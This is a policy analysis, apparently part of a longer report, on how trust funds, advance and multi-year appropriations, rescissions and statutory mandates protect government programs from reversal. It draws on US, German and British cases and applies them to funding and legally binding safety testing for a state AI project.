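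The power companies' contracts have worked better than the fund. After the department missed the 1998 deadline, the companies sued for the cost of storing their own waste, and by the end of fiscal 2020 the government had paid them $8.6 billion. A federal appeals court ruled in 2002 that this money could not come from the Nuclear Waste Fund, because the act reserved the fund for disposal. It comes instead from the Judgment Fund, a permanent account that pays claims against the government without a yearly vote. A 2024 audit estimated the liability at up to $44.5 billion, according to the American Nuclear Society's *U.S. spent fuel liability jumps to $44.5 billion*. The earmark has worked as written, and general taxpayers are paying for the delay while the fund sits unspent.

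The power plants held most of the country's 99,000 metric tons of commercial spent fuel in May 2026, and the total grows by about 2,200 tons a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026). To find willing hosts, the second Trump administration invited states in January 2026 to bid for "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", which could include storage and disposal sites, and 26 applied. The five finalists agreed to take waste from around the country in return for federal help with nuclear energy and jobs, according to the Associated Press' *Utah is a finalist for Energy Department nuclear campus, including waste storage* (2026). In December the Energy Department chose Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma to begin drafting host agreements, according to Patel's *DOE Advances Utah, Tennessee, and Oklahoma to Host-Agreement Talks* (2026). The law still permits a permanent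 repository only at Yucca Mountain, so burying the waste anywhere else would take a new act of Congress.

### Roads and parks

The Highway Trust Fund has the reverse problem, because its spending continues even though its earmarked income no longer covers it. Congress created the fund in 1956 to build the interstate highways with fuel tax revenue. The federal tax on petrol has stayed at 18.4 cents a gallon since 1993, while construction costs have risen and cars have become more fuel-efficient. Between 2008 and 2021 Congress filled the gap with about $275 billion, nearly all of it from general revenue. GAO notes that a single law in 2015 supplied $70 billion.

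By then, broad political support kept the highway program going, rather than the dedicated tax. Every state receives highway money, and builders, truckers and commuters all notice when roadworks stop. The nuclear waste program has no comparable group of supporters. The power companies wanted a repository, but they could recover their storage costs in court, and the one state that would have received the construction money didn't want the repository.

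The Land and Water Conservation Fund shows that a trust fund's money can go unspent when the fund has no authority to spend it. Congress created the fund in the 1960s to buy land for parks and help states build recreation sites, and later directed up to $900 million a year to it, mostly from offshore oil and gas. But Congress still had to appropriate the money each year, and by 2019 it had appropriated less than half of the roughly $41 billion credited to the fund.

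Congress then protected the fund's income and its spending in two separate laws. In March 2019 it made the deposits permanent, after the authority for them had lapsed the previous autumn, but spending the money still required a separate vote. In August 2020 the Great American Outdoors Act made the full $900 million available every year without a further vote. The act did not release the older unspent balance.

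The timing of the 2020 act supports Patashnik's point about incentives. In February that year, Trump's budget proposed cutting the fund almost to nothing, but in March he asked Congress to fund it fully and permanently. Cory Gardner of Colorado and Steve Daines of Montana had pressed him to change his mind. Both were Republican senators facing difficult elections that November in western states where public land is popular. The fund's supporters had argued for permanent funding for decades, and they won it when it suited politicians who would soon face voters.

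### Germany's special funds

A German "special fund" is usually permission to borrow for one purpose outside the ordinary budget, so it doesn't depend on fee income. But the debt brake, a constitutional limit on federal borrowing, can restrict it. In June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, parliament amended the constitution to let the government borrow €100 billion for the armed forces outside that limit. The amendment needed a two-thirds majority in both chambers, so the governing parties had to win over the opposition Christian Democrats. A later government would need the same majorities to use the borrowing for anything else.

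The same governing coalition tried an easier method for climate policy. It had €60 billion of unused borrowing permission from the pandemic, when an emergency exception had lifted the debt brake. It used an ordinary budget law to move this permission into a climate fund for use in later years. In November 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court struck the law down for three reasons. The government had not properly explained how the climate spending responded to the pandemic emergency, emergency borrowing permission lapses at the end of the year for which parliament grants it, and parliament had passed the law after the budget year it amended was over. The coalition lost a large part of its climate budget, and a year later it broke up in a dispute over money.

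In March 2025 parliament amended the constitution again, this time to allow a €500 billion infrastructure fund and loosen limits on defence borrowing. Germany had elected a new parliament in February, and two parties outside the political centre would hold just over a third of its seats, enough to block an amendment. The old parliament therefore voted a week before the new one met. This was a very direct case of politicians binding their successors, and it was lawful. But even a constitutional fund doesn't guarantee extra spending. Economists at the ifo Institute in Munich have complained that the government uses part of the new borrowing for projects the regular budget would otherwise have covered.

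### What a fund for AI safety would need

Of the five routes of reversal, a trust fund protects best against defunding, but only if it comes with permanent authority to spend. Without that authority, opponents can cut off a program's money by doing nothing. They can still repeal the program, although this is politically harder when people believe they have paid for a benefit. A fund helps against impoundment when the law gives particular people a right to payment that they can enforce in court, as it does for pensioners. Money for construction and grants is easier to withhold, and Richard Nixon's administration withheld highway money despite the trust fund. A president can still dismiss the people who run the program. He can't spend the earmarked money on something else, but Obama's administration ended work on the repository without redirecting its money.

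A fund for AI safety could pay for independent evaluators, inspectors, or research into how to keep AI systems under control. The closest equivalent to the nuclear fee would be a charge on data centres' electricity use. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that American data centres used about 176 billion kilowatt-hours in 2023, so a fee of 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour would have raised about $176 million that year, and their consumption has been rising fast. But much of the charge would fall on companies that have nothing to do with advanced AI. A charge on the computing power used to train the largest models would be better targeted, but its revenue could erode, as the fuel tax's has, if developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing.

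The government could also dedicate part of what it earns from the AI industry. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China if the United States received 25% of the revenue. That income would depend on each president's export policy and on whether China kept buying. A state AGI project might instead pay for its own oversight by selling access to its models. The evaluators' budget would grow with sales of the system they were judging, which would give them a reason to approve it.

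Nearly all of these sources would raise the most money when development was fastest and the least after a halt, when the project might need a great deal of safety work before it could resume. Companies paying the charge could also argue, as the power companies did, that they shouldn't pay for a program that had stopped. The founding law could address both problems by requiring the fund to build up a reserve when revenue was high and letting the evaluators draw on it during a halt without a new appropriation.

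The fund would still need defenders. Universities and laboratories in many states would lobby for it if they received its grants, much as states lobby for highway money. They would have less reason to defend the halting rule, because their grants wouldn't depend on it.

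## Do multi-year and advance appropriations survive a hostile majority?

Few programs have the permanent spending authority that keeps pensions going. The others depend on appropriations, and their founders can ask Congress to vote money for several years at once, or a year before the agency needs it. Both arrangements work well when Congress is late with its budget, but they have done much less to protect programs that Congress or the president wanted to stop.

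### One program, five kinds of funding

A four-year program that costs $25 million a year needs $100 million in all. Congress can vote the money one year at a time, all at once, or a year ahead. The agency can also sign a contract for all four years before it has most of the money. The choice matters most on October 1, when the federal fiscal year begins, because Congress usually hasn't finished its budget by then.

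| Type of funding | What the agency can commit | If Congress has passed nothing by October 1 of year two |
|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | $25 million each year, which expires on September 30 | New commitments stop |
| Multi-year appropriation | Any of the $100 million until the end of year four | Work continues on the remaining balance |
| No-year appropriation | Any of the $100 million, with no expiry date | Work continues on the remaining balance |
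| Advance appropriation | $25 million in year one, and another $25 million from October 1 of year two | Year two's money arrives on time |
| Multi-year contract, annual appropriations | Four years of work, with $25 million in hand | The contract stands, but the agency has no money for year two |

When funding lapses, the Antideficiency Act bars agencies from making new commitments and from letting most of their staff work, except to protect life or property. More often, Congress avoids a lapse by passing a continuing resolution, which funds the program at last year's rate but usually doesn't let it start anything new.

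After money expires, the agency can still use it for five years to pay bills on commitments it made before then, but not to make new commitments. A president who holds up a program's money until it expires on September 30 has in effect cancelled whatever the agency hadn't yet committed.

A multi-year contract instead makes stopping more expensive. Say the supplier spends $20 million on tooling in the first year and recovers $5 million of it in each year's price. If Congress refuses to pay for the second year, the government owes the supplier the $15 million it hasn't recovered, so cancelling saves $60 million instead of $75 million. The armed forces buy submarines and aircraft on contracts like this, mainly to get a lower price.

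Congress uses all these arrangements sparingly. A $100 million lump sum counts in full against the first year's spending ceiling, which leaves less for everything else. An advance appropriation counts against the ceiling for the year it becomes available, so it leaves that year's appropriators fewer choices. Congress's budget resolutions normally cap total advance appropriations.

### The Corporation for Public Broadcasting

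The Corporation for Public Broadcasting was a private nonprofit that Congress set up in 1967 to pass federal money to local television and radio stations. A commission created by the Carnegie Corporation, a private foundation, had recommended funding it with a tax on television sets so that it wouldn't depend on the yearly budget. Congress chose yearly appropriations instead. In 1972 Richard Nixon, who thought public television's news programs were biased against him, vetoed a bill to fund the corporation for two years.

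Congress began funding public broadcasting two years ahead in 1975. The Congressional Research Service's *Public Broadcasting* (2026) records that Gerald Ford's White House had proposed five years and that congressional leaders shortened it to two. The aim was to let stations plan programs that took years to make, and to stop politicians angry about a documentary from cutting that year's grant. A House committee wrote that advance funding would reduce both the risk and "the appearance of undue interference" in public broadcasting.

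The arrangement lasted for half a century, though Congress sometimes cut the advance money. In 1995 a new Republican majority cancelled part of the money an earlier Congress had approved for the next two years, but left most of it.

In April 2025 Donald Trump's second administration moved to dismiss three of the corporation's five remaining directors, which would have left too few to hold a valid meeting. The corporation sued, arguing that it was not a government body. In May Trump ordered the corporation to stop funding National Public Radio and the Public Broadcasting Service, the two national networks, which he accused of bias. On June 3 he asked Congress to rescind $9.4 billion, most of it foreign aid. The request included all of the corporation's advance appropriations, $535 million for each of fiscal years 2026 and 2027, or about $1.1 billion.

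The Senate removed a cut to AIDS programs abroad from the bill and passed it 51 to 48 on July 17. The House agreed 216 to 213 the next day, and Trump signed it on July 24.

Congress approved the Corporation for Public Broadcasting's fiscal 2027 money in March 2025, when Republicans already controlled both chambers and the presidency, and the same members cancelled it four months later. The rescission gave the corporation ten weeks to adjust. It would have had two more years if Congress had defunded it the ordinary way, by not adding new money.

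Advance appropriations are easy to rescind because all of the money stays uncommitted until its fiscal year begins. The corporation had already received its money for fiscal 2025 and kept it. If Congress had paid out all three years' money at the start, the stations could have had it before the majority turned against them.

On August 1 the corporation said it would wind down, and on January 5, 2026, its board voted to dissolve it. Its station grants had supplied 10.6% of public television's revenue and 6.0% of public radio's in fiscal 2024, but a far larger share at some rural stations. Some stations have cut staff or announced that they will close. The two networks have carried on with smaller budgets. Congress never repealed the 1967 act, and the Congressional Research Service notes that a later Congress could re-establish the corporation under it.

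### Why 51 votes were enough

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, because opponents can otherwise prolong debate indefinitely. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 makes an exception for rescissions that the president requests. Congress gets 45 days to approve them "on an expedited basis" (Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds*). The act limits Senate debate to ten hours, so a simple majority can pass them. Republicans held 53 seats in July 2025 and could win without the votes of Susan Collins and Lisa Murkowski.

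So it can take 60 votes to provide money and only 51 to take it back. The March law needed Democratic votes to reach 60, and ten members of the Democratic caucus voted to end debate, mainly to avoid a shutdown. The majority then cancelled part of the package without them. This is a clear example of what McCubbins and colleagues argued, that politicians who strike a legislative bargain have reason to fear one another afterwards. It also weakens Moe's point that the difficulty of passing laws protects programs, at least for their uncommitted money.

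The shortcut covers only money that the president has proposed to rescind, so a hostile Congress can't use it against a program the president supports. A hostile president still needs both chambers to approve. In 2018 Trump asked a Republican Congress to rescind about $15 billion, and the Senate refused by 50 votes to 48. The corporation's money would probably have survived 2025 if Democrats had held either chamber.

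### Veterans, tribes and vaccines

Other programs with advance appropriations have done better. Congress extended them to veterans' medical care in a 2009 law, after two decades in which the Department of Veterans Affairs' budget was late in most years. The advance grew from about $48 billion for fiscal 2011, the first year, to about $113 billion for fiscal 2025.

Veterans' hospitals and clinics stayed open throughout the 16-day government shutdown of October 2013 because Congress had funded them in advance. Disability and pension payments had no advance funding, and the Department of Veterans Affairs warned that it would run out of money for them by November. Congress extended advance funding to those payments the following year.

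One drawback of advance appropriations is that the department has to forecast its costs more than a year ahead. In July 2024 it warned that its medical funding for fiscal 2025 would fall about $12 billion short. Advance funding also doesn't protect the workforce. In July 2025 the department said it would shed nearly 30,000 staff by the end of September, even though Congress had left its medical funding unchanged.

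The Indian Health Service, which cares for about 2.8 million American Indians and Alaska Natives, depended on annual appropriations until recently. In the 35-day shutdown of 2018–19, its staff worked without pay, and some clinics run by tribes and urban Indian organisations cut services. In December 2022 Congress gave it an advance appropriation of $5.1 billion for fiscal 2024, out of a budget of about $7 billion. When the government shut down for 43 days in the autumn of 2025, the service's clinics stayed open and its staff were paid. But no permanent law requires the advance, so the service's supporters have to win it again every year.

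These two cases are good evidence that advance funding works in a shutdown, but weak evidence that it works against an opponent, because no president has asked Congress to rescind veterans' medical funding. Veterans' organisations were strong enough to win advance funding, so they could probably have defended annual funding too.

Project BioShield is closer to AI safety, because it pays for protection against disasters that may never happen. After someone mailed anthrax spores to senators and journalists in 2001, the government wanted companies to develop vaccines and treatments for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks. The government would be almost the only customer, so a company that spent years on an anthrax vaccine had to trust that a later Congress would still want to buy it. This is the same problem as the plant and the tax promise. Congress therefore set aside $5.6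 billion for the ten years from fiscal 2004, and George W. Bush signed the law creating the program in July 2004.

The government committed about $3.3 billion of the reserve to products against anthrax, smallpox, botulism and radiation. Congress took away the other $2.3 billion, 41% of the total, and nearly all of it went to related work such as earlier-stage drug development, basic research and preparation for pandemic influenza. No hostile majority was involved. The reserve was large and was being spent slowly, and drawing on it was easier than finding new money.

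Spending was slow partly because companies were paid on delivery. The first big contract, worth $878 million, went to a small company called VaxGen for a new anthrax vaccine. The government cancelled it in 2006 after VaxGen missed a deadline to start a clinical trial, and most of the money stayed in the reserve, available for other uses. When the ten years ended, Congress returned to yearly appropriations, starting with $255 million for fiscal 2014.

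### Running out the clock

A president may be able to cancel funding without the majority in both chambers that a rescission ordinarily needs. Under the Impoundment Control Act, a president who proposes a rescission may withhold the money for up to 45 days while Congress considers it, and must release it if Congress doesn't approve. In a "pocket rescission," the president sends the proposal so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before the 45 days are up.

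On August 28, 2025, with 33 days left in the fiscal year, Trump proposed to rescind $4.9 billion in foreign aid. It was the first pocket rescission in nearly 50 years, according to *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending* (Freking, 2026). Aid groups had already sued over frozen money. On September 3, a federal judge ordered the administration to commit $10.5 billion before it expired, including about $4 billion that Trump had proposed to rescind.

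The Supreme Court suspended the order for the $4 billion on September 26, four days before the deadline, and the money expired even though the suspension was provisional. In *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition* (2025), the majority did not decide whether pocket rescissions are legal. It said that the administration had made a sufficient showing that the 1974 act barred the aid groups' suit, and that the harm to the president's conduct of foreign affairs appeared to outweigh the harm to the groups. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, objecting that the Court was acting on a weighty question before any appeals court had ruled on it (Howe, *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to withhold billions in foreign-aid funding*, 2025).

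If the majority's reading holds, the main party left to enforce the act is GAO, Congress's audit office. The act lets GAO's head sue to release withheld money, but that has happened only once, in 1975. This is an odd result for a law that Congress passed to stop Nixon from withholding money. It is also hard to reconcile with the 2013 Yucca Mountain ruling, in which Judge Brett Kavanaugh wrote that a president who wants to spend less must ask Congress to rescind the money. A pocket rescission lets the president avoid spending the money just by making that request, even if Congress never approves it.

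### The law in late 2026

On September 25, 2026, Trump again proposed a late rescission, this time of about $810 million in domestic money from 11 accounts. The fiscal year had five days left, and the House was away until after the November elections. The largest part, about $567 million, was for refugee resettlement.

The White House argues that the 1974 act allows pocket rescissions because it doesn't expressly prohibit them. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) rejects this because the act requires the money to be available to commit unless Congress completes a bill rescinding it. GAO has the better reading of the text, since under the White House's reading, the rule that money must be released if Congress doesn't approve its rescission would have no effect for the last month and a half of every fiscal year. But administration officials have said they don't feel bound by GAO,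 and its opinion will probably change little unless GAO goes to court, according to Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026).

States, housing groups and education grantees sued within days. The administration can't use the foreign-affairs argument that helped it in 2025, though it can still argue that private parties may not sue. The housing groups got the quickest result. They sued on September 29 over nearly $56 million in counselling grants, and late the next day Judge Jia Cobb suspended the expiry date while she considered the case (Hood-Nuño, 2026, *US Judge blocks housing grant cuts while anti-DEI challenge proceeds*). Courts can generally extend funding like this only if somebody sues before it expires. With five days' notice, this rule favours recipients who already have lawyers and know which grant they stand to lose.

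No court has upheld a pocket rescission on its merits, but Congress hasn't tightened the law to prevent them. Roll Call's *Senate’s funding patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule* (2026) reported that a bipartisan stopgap deal in August left out language to restrict the practice. After the September proposal, Collins, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, said lawmakers were considering such language for the fiscal 2027 spending laws. Another Republican, Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana, defends the pocket rescission in Roll Call's *Appropriators seek ways to curb Trump’s spending cancellations* (2026) as a legitimate way to cut waste that Congress won't cut itself.

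Those spending laws are still unfinished. Stopgap funding runs out on December 11, and without a new law the government will have its third funding lapse of 2026 (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026). Senators expect another stopgap into February or March, which would keep programs that rely on annual funding at last year's rate for months more. The restrictions may not help much unless they are specific. *Congress Must Enact Strong Guardrails for 2027 in Spending Bills* (2026), an advocacy paper from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, found that the administration often ignored protections in the 2026 laws that were non-binding or had no means of enforcement. Some binding protections, such as a deadline for an agency to send out its grants, did have an effect.

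### Money that has already left the building

Recipients are in a stronger position once an agency has committed the money to them, and stronger still once it has paid. To protect a $20 billion climate program, the Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund, the Biden administration awarded the money to nonprofits and moved it into accounts at Citibank before leaving office. When Congress repealed the program in July 2025, it could rescind only the small amount that the Environmental Protection Agency hadn't committed.

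The new administration targeted the rest by alleging mismanagement and possible fraud, freezing the accounts and terminating the grants. In August 2026 the full federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that the terminations were improper, reversing an earlier decision by three of its judges. The nonprofits still wouldn't get access to the money at once, because the court gave the agency time to go to the Supreme Court (Phillis, 2026, *Divided federal appeals court says Trump administration was wrong to terminate climate funds*). By the time of the ruling, they had gone nearly a year and a half without the money, which is long enough to ruin many organisations.

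Days later, another appeals court ruled against a mass freeze of thousands of grants under two Biden-era laws, the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act and the Inflation Reduction Act (which also created the Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund). But the court also said agencies couldn't be forced to pay out the grants (Guillén, 2026, *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants*). A grantee may therefore show that the government broke the law and still not get paid.

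An advance appropriation typically becomes ordinary one-year money once its year begins, so a president can withhold it until it expires. No-year money doesn't expire. An administration can still withhold it unlawfully, but the money will still be there if a court rules two years later. An ordinary rescission can still cancel any of it that hasn't been committed, and BioShield shows that a large balance attracts other claims.

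The strongest case for advance funding in a state AGI project is that it would protect safety evaluation from ordinary government shutdowns. In October 2025 the agency that oversees American nuclear weapons sent home about 1,400 of its federal staff, while the contractors who run its laboratories and plants kept working for a time on money they already had. A shutdown could likewise send home an AI project's government evaluators while the company kept training the model. A year of advance funding for the evaluators would prevent that at little cost.

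Multi-year or advance appropriations would not protect safety commitments from a president and Congress who both wanted them gone. No-year money, committed early to outside evaluators under contracts with a cancellation charge, would be harder to take back. But these contracts would only oblige the government to pay for testing models, so a later government could pay in full and ignore the results.

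## How much does a statutory mandate add to an executive order?

A contract can oblige the government to pay for safety tests, but only a legal duty can make officials run the tests or act on the results. The first American attempt to create such a duty for advanced AI was Executive Order 14110, which Joe Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report it to the government and hand over the results of their safety tests. No publicly known model had used that many operations at the time. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents demand information from industry.

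An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch, and the next president can withdraw it with a signature. Donald Trump did that on his first day back in office in January 2025, as ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* recounts. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation requiring quarterly reports but hadn't finished it. The reporting duty had lasted less than fifteen months, and Congress never voted on it. (The Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's program to build AI for science, also began with an executive order.)

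### The center that outlived the order

Biden had also directed the Commerce Department to create an AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2023, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). It tested new models under voluntary agreements with their developers. The institute survived the revocation, but in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, promising that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*). It continued testing models much as before.

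The center had a harder time in 2026. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started, partly because he had worked for Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST, the center's parent institute, has filled in since (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In June the administration told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models. Publication didn't stop completely, because NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after the press reported the instruction. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts three published evaluations, all of Chinese models.

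After Trump ordered the executive branch in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the center changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to two former officials cited in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), officials at the center were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

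None of this required a vote, because the center "lacks a formal authorization from Congress", according to FedScoop. Congress has written comparable bodies into law. According to Lawfare, it did so for the National Security Agency's AI Security Center and later ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee to plan for artificial general intelligence. Both provisions were in the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. A testing center in the Commerce Department fits less obviously in that bill, which may be one reason Congress has not yet authorized it.

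Congress has come closest with the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee approved unanimously in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill doesn't appear to have passed either chamber, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January. The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) is a good test of how much a statute adds, because the events of 2026 show what the center needed protection from.

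| What happened, or could have | Would the bill have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| The White House removed the director | No. The commerce secretary must appoint a qualified director but may dismiss that person at will |
| The post has had no permanent holder since July | No. The three-month deadline for an appointment runs only from the bill's enactment |
| The administration stopped the center publishing assessments | No. The director "may" publish them |
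| Trump gave the testing of models' cyber abilities to other agencies | No, but the center would have a right to join White House discussions of AI policy |
| The administration closes the center | Yes, for five years, after which the section expires |

Transformer argues that the bill would help insulate the center from politics and attract staff. It probably would, since people are more willing to join an office that can't suddenly close. But the bill wouldn't have stopped most of what went wrong. It also authorizes only $20 million a year, which Congress would still have to appropriate. The center received up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, and its British counterpart has almost six times the center's total funding.

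The bill doesn't restore the reporting duty either. A separate proposal from July, the FRONTIER Act, would require large developers to undergo independent audits and report serious incidents (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). For now, the government relies on companies to share information voluntarily. Egan, Michaels and Withers, in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, expect this to prove insufficient as sharing becomes more costly for the companies, and want officials to have a plan ready to make it compulsory.

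A Democratic majority takes over in January, and Chamber of Progress, a tech policy coalition, has already asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). If Congress does, much of what the statute adds to an executive order will depend on how it is drafted.

### What makes a duty bind

A mandate is hard for an unwilling official to ignore when the law orders a specific act, usually with the word "shall", sets a date and a measure of success, and names the official responsible. The official also needs money to do the work, and someone must be able to sue if it isn't done. The parties that won the Yucca Mountain ruling had all of this, but they still got only as much work as the remaining money would buy.

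In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court explained why the duty must be specific. Congress had told the Bureau of Land Management to keep some public land in Utah suitable for preservation as wilderness. Environmental groups sued because the bureau was letting off-road vehicles damage the land. The justices unanimously ruled against them. They held that a court can order an agency to take a discrete action that the law requires, but can't enforce a broad goal, because judges would end up running the agency day to day. Even when a court orders an agency to decide something, it usually can't tell the agency what to decide.

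A clear "shall" may not be enough if the plaintiff lacks standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Federal immigration law says officials "shall" detain certain noncitizens, and when the Biden administration set narrower priorities, Texas and Louisiana sued over the costs they bore. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the states had no standing. Brett Kavanaugh, who had ordered the nuclear commission back to work ten years earlier, wrote the main opinion. Congress can't solve the problem just by letting anyone sue. The Endangered Species Act does that, but in 1992 the Court turned away conservationists who could show only that they hoped to see the animals someday.

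Standing is a particular problem for rules against catastrophic AI risk. If a project skips a safety test, it slightly raises everyone's risk of disaster, but nobody can show a personal injury until the disaster happens. A duty to publish is easier to enforce. In 1998 the Court let a group of voters sue because they couldn't get information that, on their reading of election law, they were entitled to see. So a law that requires the government to publish test results may give people standing to demand those results, even if they couldn't have sued over a skipped test.

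Secrecy can take that advantage away. In 2013 lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law. Because the surveillance was secret, they couldn't show that the government was likely to intercept their communications, and the Court rejected the challenge for that reason. AI testing is becoming more secret too. Trump's June 2026 order told three agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, and it lets the head of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers and researchers, according to the Office of Senator Budd (2026). The White House also finalized a voluntary framework for testing models in August and still hadn't released it in September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026)). Some of this secrecy is justified, since a detailed report on how a model breaks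 into computers could help criminals, but citizens can't enforce a standard if they don't know what it is.

### One duty, drafted twice

Suppose Congress wants a state AGI project to test its models before using them. A hurried drafter might write:

> The Secretary shall ensure that the project's models undergo appropriate safety testing.

A more suspicious drafter, who expects a later secretary to dislike the rule, might write:

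> Before the project gives anyone outside the test team access to a new model, the Chief Evaluator shall run every test in Schedule A. Within 14 days of finishing, the Chief Evaluator shall publish which tests the model passed and failed. The project may not spend money to operate a model that has failed a test. Any person who requests these results and does not receive them may sue. Congress appropriates $50 million a year for this work, available until spent.

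Both versions use "shall". Under the first, a hostile secretary can order one afternoon of testing and call it appropriate. A judge following the Utah ruling would probably decline to say what better testing would involve. The secretary could also test the model properly, learn that it is dangerous and release it anyway.

Under the second version, a judge can easily determine whether the evaluator ran the tests and whether the results came out within 14 days. Delay also works against a secretary who wants to use the model, because it stays locked up until someone runs the tests. The secretary therefore has a reason to keep the evaluators funded. The project bears the same burden of proof that drug companies face. The spending ban adds a personal risk for officials, because knowingly violating the Antideficiency Act is a crime, although prosecutors appear never to have brought a case.

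A determined secretary could still get around the second version. The project could describe a new model as an update to an old one or classify the results, or the secretary could appoint a chief evaluator who runs the tests badly. Precise requirements can also become outdated. A test that is hard for today's models may be useless for evaluating models three years later, and Biden's computing threshold could have become outdated too. Congress could let the evaluator add tests to the schedule but require a new law to remove any. This would prevent tests from being quietly dropped, but the schedule would fill up with useless ones over time.

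### USAID

The U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID) shows how little protection an agency gets from a law that only establishes it. John F. Kennedy created the agency by executive order in 1961, and for decades a president could arguably have closed it the same way. In 1998 Congress passed a law reorganizing the foreign-affairs agencies. The law gave the president a short window to abolish USAID, but Bill Clinton kept it. After that, the statute provided that "there is" such an agency within the executive branch.

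That wording does not instruct anyone to do anything, set a minimum staff, or list work that the agency must do. Other laws did direct money to particular kinds of aid and required the administration to consult Congress before reorganizing the agency, but the administration acted faster than anyone could enforce them. By March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio had cancelled 83% of the agency's programs, and on July 1 the State Department took over what was left, although Congress had not abolished the agency.

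Employees and aid groups sued early but won little lasting relief. In February Judge Carl Nichols let the administration put staff on leave, finding that their unions probably had to take their complaints to the boards that handle federal employment disputes. In March another judge, Theodore Chuang, found that the shutdown had probably violated the Constitution in several ways, including by making a decision that belonged to Congress. An appeals court suspended his order ten days later. Disputes over impoundment hindered the groups that sued over the agency's money.

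The 1998 law did have an effect, since it was Judge Chuang's reason for saying that only Congress could close the agency. But a judge can't easily rebuild an organization after its staff have found other jobs and its clinics abroad have shut, so a legal victory a year later is worth much less.

### Britain's climate targets

The UK Climate Change Act 2008 is much closer to the suspicious drafter's version. It requires a named minister, the Secretary of State, to ensure that the country's net greenhouse gas emissions in 2050 are at least 100% below their 1990 level. (The original target was 80%, and Theresa May's Conservative government raised it in 2019.) Ministers must also set a legal limit on emissions for each five-year period, about twelve years before it starts, and publish plans for meeting it. An independent Climate Change Committee advises on the limits and reports every year on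 progress, and the government must reply.

British courts also grant standing more readily. A campaign group with a serious interest in a subject can usually bring a case without proving it has suffered an injury. In 2022 the High Court ruled for Friends of the Earth and others against the government's net zero strategy. Officials had calculated that the policies they could quantify would deliver only about 95% of the cuts needed in the mid-2030s, and the published strategy left this out. The government wrote a new plan, which the court also found unlawful in 2024 because the minister had assumed every policy would work in full.

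Both judgments ordered the government to produce a better plan, not to cut emissions. The act also didn't stop Rishi Sunak from delaying the ban on new petrol cars from 2030 to 2035, since it leaves the choice of policies to ministers. Still, Britain has met its first three five-year limits, and its emissions are about half what they were in 1990. The act can't be the only reason, because emissions were already falling as gas replaced coal. But it has made governments explain in public how they expect to meet the target, and this has continued through changes of prime minister.

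The main threat now is repeal. The Conservatives, then in opposition, supported the act in 2008, and only a handful of MPs voted against it. In October 2025 the party's leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it if she won power, and Reform UK also wants to abandon net zero. Either party could repeal the act with an ordinary majority in Parliament. The act survived several changes of government while the main parties agreed with it, so it is hard to tell how much the act itself protected the policy, and the parties' agreement may have mattered more.

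### An agency that ministers can't close

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds risky scientific research that may take many years to produce results. The ARIA Act 2022 bars ministers from dissolving it for ten years, until February 2032. After that, they can close it by regulation, with Parliament's approval.

The ban offers limited protection, because Parliament can repeal the act at any time. Ministers also choose the agency's chair and decide how much to give it, since the act allows grants but doesn't require them or set a minimum. A government that disliked ARIA could obey the ban by keeping the agency open but giving it no money for research. No government has tried this. Labour kept funding the agency after taking over from the Conservatives in 2024, but the party had supported the idea from the start.

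The ten-year ban also protects the agency but not any particular part of its work. ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI program funds research on ways to give mathematical guarantees about how AI systems will behave. The act doesn't mention the program, and ARIA can drop it at any time.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

Congress has passed at least one provision about AI and catastrophic risk, Section 1638 of the defense bill for fiscal 2025, which concerns the use of AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. Encode, an advocacy group that helped write the provision, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it ensures the final decision to use such weapons remains "firmly under human control".

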